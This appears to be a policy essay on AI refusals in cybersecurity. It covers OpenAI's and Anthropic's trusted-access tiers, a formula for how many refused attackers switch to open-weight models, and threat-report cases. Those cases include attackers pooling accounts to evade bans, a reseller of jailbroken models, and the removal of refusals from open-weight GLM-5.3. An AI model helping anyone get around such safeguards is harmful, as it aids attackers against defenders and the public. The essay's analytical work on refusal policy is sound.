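A prompt cannot prove that the user has permission, so *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) recommends that the service supply this information itself instead of leaving users to assert it. Under trusted access, which does roughly this, the developer checks a person or organization once, and the service then applies looser safeguards to the approved account.

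OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to a request depends on the user's level of access. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a small server to test it on. If the user then asks it to attack a live website, it declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more closely vetted users, complies.

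Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have several levels of access. OpenAI calls its program Daybreak, and the details of Anthropic's are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. In early December 2026 they compared as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First level | Blue: code review, malware analysis, incident response | Defense: similar work |
| Higher levels | Red: authorized attack tests and advanced research on flaws | Red Team: authorized attack tests and exploit development. Specialized: tests of systems such as power grids |
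| Individuals | Blue only | Defense only |
| Newest models at the first level | Standard safeguards | Reduced safeguards |
| Limits on users | Administrators choose approved staff | Up to 75 people for Red Team and 25 for Specialized |
| Work for customers | Only through a separate partner program | Separate approval for each service |

OpenAI mainly limits which of its models refuse less, while Anthropic mainly limits which tasks its models will do. An independent researcher approved for Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The same researcher could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 to analyze malware but not to develop exploits.

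This partly reverses the companies' positions from the spring, when Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. At the time, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, OpenAI argued against restricting such models to a small group of approved partners.

Anthropic verifies individuals by asking for a government identity document and sometimes a live photograph. OpenAI requires an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. Organizations go through a business check, with more requirements at higher levels. For example, a company's internal attack-testing team must show Anthropic evidence of a security program and of its members' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

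Approved users still have limits. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage at every level. It also keeps records of what users do, unless their organization is exempt, so that staff can review activity that automated tools flag. OpenAI leaves its looser safeguards off by default, and its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells administrators to turn them on only for approved staff and internal work.

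Blue access, the first level of approval, may change little for advanced work. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of requests for tasks such as chaining several flaws into one attack. Blue access raised this to only 2.0 percent, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent. The previous Cyber model had completed 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. The test does not cover the everyday tasks Blue is meant for, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary incident responder would fare.

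Another approach is to give defenders a model's results without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from a malicious user steering the model, and that tools returning only a patch or an alert are much safer. Anthropic's code scans with Mythos 5 work this way, and customers can use them without passing the cybersecurity checks. The protection is weaker for open-source software, because anyone can obtain the code and a suggested patch reveals the flaw it repairs. A scanner also would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed to ask its own questions about an attack.

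### Who is left out

Trusted access resolves Saxe's objection only for defenders who can get it. A small water utility may not know that the programs exist, or may fail their security requirements. From December 15, 2026, even Anthropic's Defense level requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived API keys. These rules make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account, but the organizations that most need help are the least likely to qualify.

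Such organizations usually buy protection from specialists. Axios reports that OpenAI lets companies including CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build its models into their security products and services. Anthropic allows approved firms to use Claude on a customer's behalf if the firm's staff review the work and the customer never uses the model directly. A utility that can afford such a supplier could benefit without applying for access itself.

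Money is a separate obstacle. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to defenders of essential services also covers training and technical support, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. But its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that OpenAI guarantees neither eligibility nor a timeline.

Volunteer maintainers can apply to both companies as individuals. The first level covers most of what they need, including checking whether a reported flaw is real. They still need a paid plan, and on Anthropic's cheapest one they pay extra to use Mythos. Maintainers who work under a pseudonym would also have to reveal their identity to the company. These requirements are reasonable for a professional, but they are a lot to ask of someone who maintains a small library unpaid in the evenings.

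Defenders outside the United States face limits that better security cannot remove. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it reviews every application for its highest level together with the US government. The order that cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June also showed that access can depend on US government decisions.

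Some of these limits make sense, since a government could force a local security firm to hand over an exploit. But a hospital in an excluded country uses much the same software as an American one and faces the same criminals. It benefits when an American defender gets a shared program fixed, but it gets no help with its own network. Its staff can turn to an open-weight model for that help, probably a Chinese one, as Hugging Face did.

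### When someone abuses an approved account

An approved account is valuable to a criminal because it gives access to a strong model with fewer refusals. The criminal might steal an account, recruit an employee who has one, or apply under a false identity.

The programs guard best against stolen credentials. A stolen password is not enough to log in if the account also needs a hardware key. OpenAI normally accepts API requests for its most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher levels, which may deter some dishonest employees.

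Identity checks can also fail. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned stronger measures to keep unauthorized users out. OpenAI later found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual accounts affected and invited their holders to apply again. This inconvenienced any legitimate defenders among them, but it shows the company can withdraw access quickly when it doubts its own checks.

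A dishonest user who passes every check is harder to stop, because the user can claim to have permission to test a system and the service usually has no way to confirm this with the system's owner. Monitoring may reveal a pattern, such as attacks on many unrelated companies, and the developer can then close the account and give investigators a verified name. But the developer cannot recover an exploit that the user has already copied, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for exploit development than for malware analysis, where a dishonest user gains less.

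Trusted access therefore gives up some protection in exchange for faster hardening. The exchange is better when an equally capable open-weight model already exists, because a criminal gains little from an approved account. It is riskier with a new model with no open equivalent, which may be why OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models for Blue users.

### Access during an emergency

Speed matters most once an attack has begun. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal systems in one weekend. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Customers who reach Mythos through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days after approval. OpenAI does not promise a specific timeline.

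Even a two-day wait for trusted access would be too long for an organization that applies after discovering an intruder. An organization that already has access can extend it to more of its staff within minutes. Trusted access can therefore work in an emergency, but only for defenders who applied beforehand.

Prior approval might not have been enough for Hugging Face either, because at around that time Anthropic's program reduced safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, not on Fable. Incident response and malware analysis now fall under the Defense level, which includes Mythos, though Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. Account security can also cause delays. A Daybreak user who has lost every means of logging in except a recovery key must wait 48 hours to regain the account.

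Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. Cisco Talos suggests cheaper options, such as renting computing power from a host that adds no safeguards of its own, or using a commercial model for daily work and automatically sending refused requests to a smaller unrestricted one. Hospitals or utilities could also share the cost of one model, although they might all need it at once during an attack on their whole industry. Cisco Talos recommends that organizations first measure how often their current model refuses them. A security team could do that in an afternoon by giving the model records from a past incident.

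## What refusals still achieve once an equal open-weight model is available

Security teams and criminals who expect refusals can both keep an open-weight model in reserve. Once such a model matches the closed ones on a dangerous task, how much refusals still protect depends on how many refused attackers make the effort to use it.

### Adding the switching share

Call that fraction the switching share, m. It is the share of refused attackers who go on to use an open-weight model to the same effect. The earlier formula for two layers of defense assumed that a refused attacker gave up. If some of them switch instead, refusals stop only r(1 − m) of the attempts:

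Harm = N(1 − r(1 − m))(1 − s)

N is again the number of attempts, r is the share that closed models refuse, and s is the share of the remaining attempts that hardening stops. The table uses N = 100 and r = 0.9. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrations, not estimates.

| Switching share (m) | Attempts that refusals fail to stop | Successful attacks if s = 0.5 | Successful attacks if s = 0.9 |
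|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 41 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

If nobody switches, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents four successful attacks. At m = 0.8, the same increase prevents almost 33, because hardening is the only defense against many more attempts. Refusals still stop 18 attempts in 100 at that level of switching.

Under the formula, though, tightening refusals achieves much less than keeping them. With no switching, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the number of attempts that get past, from 10 to 5. When the switching share m is 0.8, the same change lowers the number only from 82 to 81, while reducing m to 0.7 would lower it to 73. So once an equal open-weight model exists, making that model harder to misuse is worth far more than making closed models stricter.

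An average switching share also overstates the benefit of refusals if the most dangerous attackers are the most likely to switch. Suppose skilled attackers make 20 of the 100 attempts and all of them switch, while beginners make the other 80 and three quarters of them switch. The average is still 0.8, and refusals still stop 18 attempts, but all 18 come from beginners. If hardening stops half of the skilled attempts and 90 percent of the beginners', refusals reduce successful attacks from 18 to 16.2, or by only 10 percent, even though they stop 18 percent of attempts.

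### What makes an attacker switch

Removing a model's refusals is no longer much of an obstacle. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that removing them from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200. Most attackers would not have to pay even that, because modified copies were circulating by the end of September.

Running the model requires substantial hardware. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and the smaller Flash version has 320 billion. Z.ai kept the architecture of GLM-5.2, which Saxe says someone can run privately on eight H200s, Nvidia data-center chips, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe expects the hardware requirement to fall as people publish compressed versions. One reader replied that criminals might not have taken up DeepSeek's V4 models in greater numbers because large models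 are hard to install and the companies that host them may be watching.

People without the hardware to run an open-weight model can easily pay for a hosted one. Z.ai sells subscriptions to GLM-5.3 from $18 a month, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivaled. But hosted requests pass through a company's servers, so the host can filter them, log them and ban users. Z.ai restricts the riskiest hacking functions on its own service, but other hosts may do nothing, as in Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. The switching share therefore depends partly on companies that trained no model. If the large hosts screened requests as carefully as the best closed services do, an attacker would need private hardware or a host that did not screen requests.

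Saxe expects criminals to sell access to hosted open-weight models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. There is a partial precedent in Xanthorox, an underground service that advertised an independent model but, as Google reported in February 2026, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones. An AI company can cut off that kind of reseller once it finds the accounts. If the reseller hosts an open-weight model instead, there are no such accounts to find, and its customers still don't need the skill or chips to run a model themselves.

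An attacker also has to know what to do with the model. Vonk describes an Anthropic researcher who had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher, however, knew which target to choose, how to set up the test and how to recognize a real result. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox also needed costly preparation.

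People also tend to keep using a tool they know, and much of what attackers ask for looks harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. A closed model will answer most such questions, so an attacker has no reason to switch until the model refuses a request.

So m probably varies by task. Small models that run on a laptop can write a decent phishing letter, so m may already be close to 1 for that task. For a long intrusion into a defended network, even an attacker willing to switch may find no open-weight model that works as well. In biology, nobody has established which open-weight models are equally capable or who would use them.

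### Which models attackers have been using

Published threat reports show attackers combining models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it to research how they could automate more of the work with DeepSeek. An influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. Its operators had returned after an earlier disruption. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), adversaries in these cases typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. OpenAI also confirmed that one group it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently exposed.

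Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble.ai sells tools for detecting deepfakes, told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's findings showed bad actors switching to another model when they get banned. Ahmed's business benefits from that reading, and the cases support only part of it. They show people using several models, often side by side, but not how many banned users found a replacement or whether it was as good. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude also differs from moving to a downloaded model, because Anthropic can refuse and ban the user too. Such a move therefore tests r across the closed services and provides little evidence about m.

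The closest thing to an observed switch to another model is a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician soon to be prime minister. The six-part plan included posting negative comments, sending complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

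The refusal did not stop the operation, but it is unclear whether the user switched models. Other reports that the user pasted into ChatGPT described teams running DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user had also drafted most of the plan before asking for help, and claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. An organization of that size can run a smear campaign without any model, so the refusal may have withheld little uplift.

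In May 2026, by contrast, Google reported attackers who worked hard to keep using closed models. One group that Google associates with China tried to use a program that automatically registers premium accounts, passes the bot checks, and immediately cancels the accounts. Another used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that a ban on one has little effect. Anthropic had earlier reported intruders who directed its models through successive stages of a break-in. Some malware depends on a closed model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the assets behind it.

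These groups include some of the attackers best able to set up their own model. They recycled accounts instead, which suggests that closed models were still worth the trouble and is evidence for a switching share well below 1. However, Google published its findings on May 11, about a month before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Saxe argues that the release changed everything because attackers who ran a private copy no longer risked exposure by the company providing the model. Before then, according to Saxe, even attackers who kept an account and coaxed the model into helping had to accept that the company was recording every step and could later expose their methods and targets.

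None of this yields an estimate of m. A company can observe only the attackers who use its own service, and no one receives usage data from a model run on private hardware. If half of all attackers switched to open-weight models tomorrow, closed developers would see fewer attackers, much as they would if their refusals had deterred them.

### Stopping people who do not look further

Refusals will still stop people who lack the skill or persistence to find an alternative. A teenager who, after an argument, asks a chatbot how to make a bomb may drop the idea when it declines. An employee who wants revenge on a former boss and has never heard of open-weight models may do the same. Even Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this benefit.

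The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. Tests of refusals measure what a model does, and nobody has followed refused users to see what they did next. The argument is stronger than the earlier calculation with beginners implies, for two reasons. That calculation assumed hardening would stop 90 percent of their attempts, which is reasonable for attacks on a well-run company but not for violence against one unprotected person. A capable model could also improve beginners' chances the most, so refusing to help them may prevent more harm per attempt than refusing to help an expert who would manage without it.

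The argument gets weaker as switching gets easier. If a criminal service offers GLM-5.3 without refusals for a monthly fee, finding it may take no more persistence than buying a stolen password does now. Police action against such services would help preserve the value of refusals by keeping m low among people who would not build anything themselves.

### Detecting attackers and collecting evidence

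The posts OpenAI found criticizing Takaichi had few views, and the user's report said that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The user's requests to ChatGPT helped investigators much more than the refusal had helped Takaichi. They contained a distinctive hashtag, which let OpenAI match the plan to real posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. Other requests described over 100 tactics for silencing critics, and OpenAI linked several of them to fake accounts and websites, one of which it had first exposed in 2024. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators making the same mistake again by having ChatGPT edit work reports that revealed their security precautions.

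Investigators can get this kind of evidence only from people who stay on a monitored service. That is a reason to keep models closed and logged, but not obviously a reason for them to refuse. A service could answer more requests and monitor what users did with the answers. Saxe accepts that attackers will sometimes reach closed models if that is necessary to get them to defenders. Strict refusals could even reduce what investigators learn, by driving a group like this one to machines nobody can monitor.

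Refusals also help with detection, because a user who rewords a refused request six times reveals more about their intentions than one who gets an answer on the first try. A provider can reasonably let an attacker proceed in order to observe a clumsy hashtag campaign, but not when the request is for a working exploit or a nerve gas recipe, which can do harm once the user has a copy. A closed service should probably refuse requests that are dangerous in themselves and rely on monitoring for the editing, translating and planning that both attackers and office workers ask for.

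### Not being the easiest source

A closed developer's refusals still matter when an equal model is free to download, because switching to that model takes effort and carries risk. At m = 0.8, one refused attacker in five does not switch, usually because of an obstacle such as hardware, setup or the risk of a dishonest seller. A closed model without refusals would remove all of these obstacles, since it runs on any phone, needs no installation and comes with customer support.

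The formula's r describes all closed services together, so the 18 attempts that refusals still stop are those that every suitable service refuses. If one service drops its refusals, most of those 18 people can go there, whatever the others do. The remaining benefit therefore depends on the closed service with the weakest refusals, and the FAR.AI comparison of July 2026 showed that these services differed widely.

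This makes refusals more fragile than they appear in the table. Once open-weight models are available, raising the strictest service's refusal rate from 95 to 97 percent does almost nothing, but bringing the weakest service up to the standard of the others still helps because it removes the easiest alternative.

### The lead of the closed frontier

Open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones, but closed models keep improving too. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 still scored more than 20 percentage points below Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who needed the extra capability of those models could not get it by downloading GLM-5.3.

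The switching share therefore applies to one capability at a time. It starts at zero when a closed model first acquires the capability and begins to rise when an open-weight model matches it. Each new capability has its own lead time, during which refusals are as useful as ever. This seems to be the strongest reason for keeping refusals, because it does not rely on attackers being lazy or careless.

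Judging whether an open-weight model has caught up requires testing the specific capability that refusals restrict. In July, American and British government evaluators tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored only a few points below the leading closed models on an index of general ability, but it did not achieve the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. A developer that had relaxed its refusals on exploits because Kimi K3 seemed equal overall would have made a serious mistake. About six weeks later, GLM-5.3 did come close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

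Refusals on the newest capability do not protect anyone from misuse of last year's capabilities, a limit that follows from Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed capability.

### Weighing refusals against their costs

Refusals are worth keeping only if their remaining benefit outweighs the harm they do to legitimate users, especially defenders. The formula gives a rough limit on that harm. At m = 0.8 and s = 0.5, there are 41 successful attacks with refusals and 50 without. If dropping refusals helped defenders enough to raise s above 0.59, society would be better off without them. At m = 0.95, the threshold is only about 0.52.

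Those thresholds are low enough to take seriously, given how often models have refused defenders. But they compare refusals with no refusals, and a developer has better options than either. Trusted access removes part of the burden on defenders while keeping refusals in place for users without it. A developer can also vary its strictness according to whether open-weight models already have the capability. Refusing to find a bug that any free model can find stops almost no determined attackers and frustrates programmers, so developers should drop such refusals first and keep refusals on abilities that no open-weight model has yet until last. Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks already works on this principle.

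Anthropic's newer filters are cheap to run, so switching them off would save little money. The people who build and test them are a larger resource, and some of their skills would carry over to finding flaws in other people's software. Political attention may be the scarcest resource. Lawfare recommends that governments put less effort into mandating strong guardrails and more into tightening security across public and private systems. The table supports that advice for capabilities that are already downloadable, but it does not support neglecting the rules for the next model, whose capabilities cannot be downloaded yet.

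### After the release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was a rough test of these arguments. Three days after Z.ai announced it on August 14, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that the model's lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the same capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models and compete with Z.ai. Brockman's warning also came a few weeks after OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face.

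The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in response on October 6 that GLM-5.3 had by every measure crossed the threshold that made Claude Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. Yet more than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no step change in risk. People who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a testable prediction, and he thought they were on course to be wrong. Blanco (2026) likewise reported in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6.

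A run of critical disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". It included the flaw in PHP and another in GitLab, a service where companies store and manage their code. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisited the claim on October 30. He mostly stood by it but admitted he was nervous and stressed that he is not a security expert. He thought "fine" had been the wrong word for anyone who had not already expected a period of turbulence. He expected a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

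Lambert went back to check what people said in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster." Anthropic wrote that if such capabilities spread, the fallout "could be severe." Lambert found both claims exaggerated. He thought the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more reasonable in predicting "chaos", and observed that the chaos had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products.

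Lambert's defense of the original claim has some force. He points out that an attacker using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website and get victims to visit it. He read reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was coping. The disclosures are poor evidence for either side, since they show that someone found a flaw, not that anyone used it. While he was writing, news broke that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. He considered this a weak indicator because the industry has suffered large thefts for years, with or without AI.

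### What two quiet months can show

A period without catastrophes is evidence against predictions that they would be frequent. If GLM-5.3 caused one catastrophe a month on average, the chance of seeing none in the two months to the end of October would be about 14 percent. Someone who initially thought that rate and no catastrophes at all were equally likely should now put the probability of the monthly rate at about 12 percent.

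Two quiet months after a release provide almost no evidence against the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the release created a 10 percent chance each year of a catastrophe such as a failed power grid or a wiped-out banking system, the chance of two quiet months would still be about 98 percent. Someone who began at even odds that the release had created this risk would still be at nearly even odds afterward. The risk would be ample reason to have kept the weights private, but waiting until October could not have revealed it.

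Attacks also take time to prepare, and an intruder may spend months inside a network before anyone notices. Even then, investigators often cannot tell which model was involved. In the spring, Google found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. Google was confident that AI had helped write the code, because it had a tidy textbook style and included an invented severity score. It believed the criminals had not used Gemini, but it could not identify the model they had used. Attackers may therefore be using GLM-5.3 even though no attacks have been attributed to it.

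The claim about April also fails to account for the repairs defenders made before August. When attackers downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of that month, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to repair software since the spring. If the Mythos weights had been released in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws, and defenders would have had no head start. We would expect a calm September whether the danger had been exaggerated or the delay had worked. To know which, we would need to know how many of the flaws that attackers could have exploited in April had been fixed on users' machines by August, and nobody has published that figure.

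The record does count against the most dramatic predictions. Downloading a model with these abilities did not enable large numbers of people to bring down essential services within weeks. This is consistent with finding and exploiting a flaw being only one of several obstacles for attackers, and with many attackers not yet having changed their tools. They could still do so without any new model.

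### Clauses about rivals' releases

Some developers' safety policies address the possibility that another company will release an equal model without safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks, allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for a high-risk capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

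A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a similar allowance. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

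The reasoning comes from setting m = 1 in the formula. If every refused attacker can get the same help elsewhere, refusing prevents nothing and still burdens legitimate users. A policy that ignored this would require a developer to keep refusing to provide information that any search engine could supply. It would also put careful companies at a lasting disadvantage and perhaps push their customers toward careless ones.

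The objection is that each developer can point to another to justify relaxing its refusals. If one company relaxes its refusals because of an open-weight model, a second can also cite the first company, and a third can cite both. Each change looks small to the company making it, but if the switching share is only 0.8, the first change gives an easy alternative to the 18 attackers in 100 whom refusals were still stopping. After that, the remaining companies can truthfully say that their own refusals achieve very little.

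OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't rule it out. It is easy to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards, so the condition would still let OpenAI make a large reduction in its own safeguards. Much therefore depends on the requirement to show that overall risk would not rise, and on who checks the evidence. Kimi K3 shows how easily a company could mistake general ability for equality on the dangerous task. Testing by an outside body such as CAISI or AISI, on that task and with the rival's safeguards removed, would make a claim of equality harder to exaggerate.

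It also matters whether the rival's model is open or closed. A closed developer can add missing safeguards later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so the right response to a careless closed release is to press for repair and keep one's own safeguards in place until then. Published weights can't be recalled, so an open-weight release justifies relaxing refusals, but only for what that model can actually do. The next capability may not follow as quickly, because in July both the US and Chinese governments were considering measures against the release of Chinese open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 the following month, but a developer that had already removed its safeguards in expectation of the next release would have lost whatever extra time such measures might bring.
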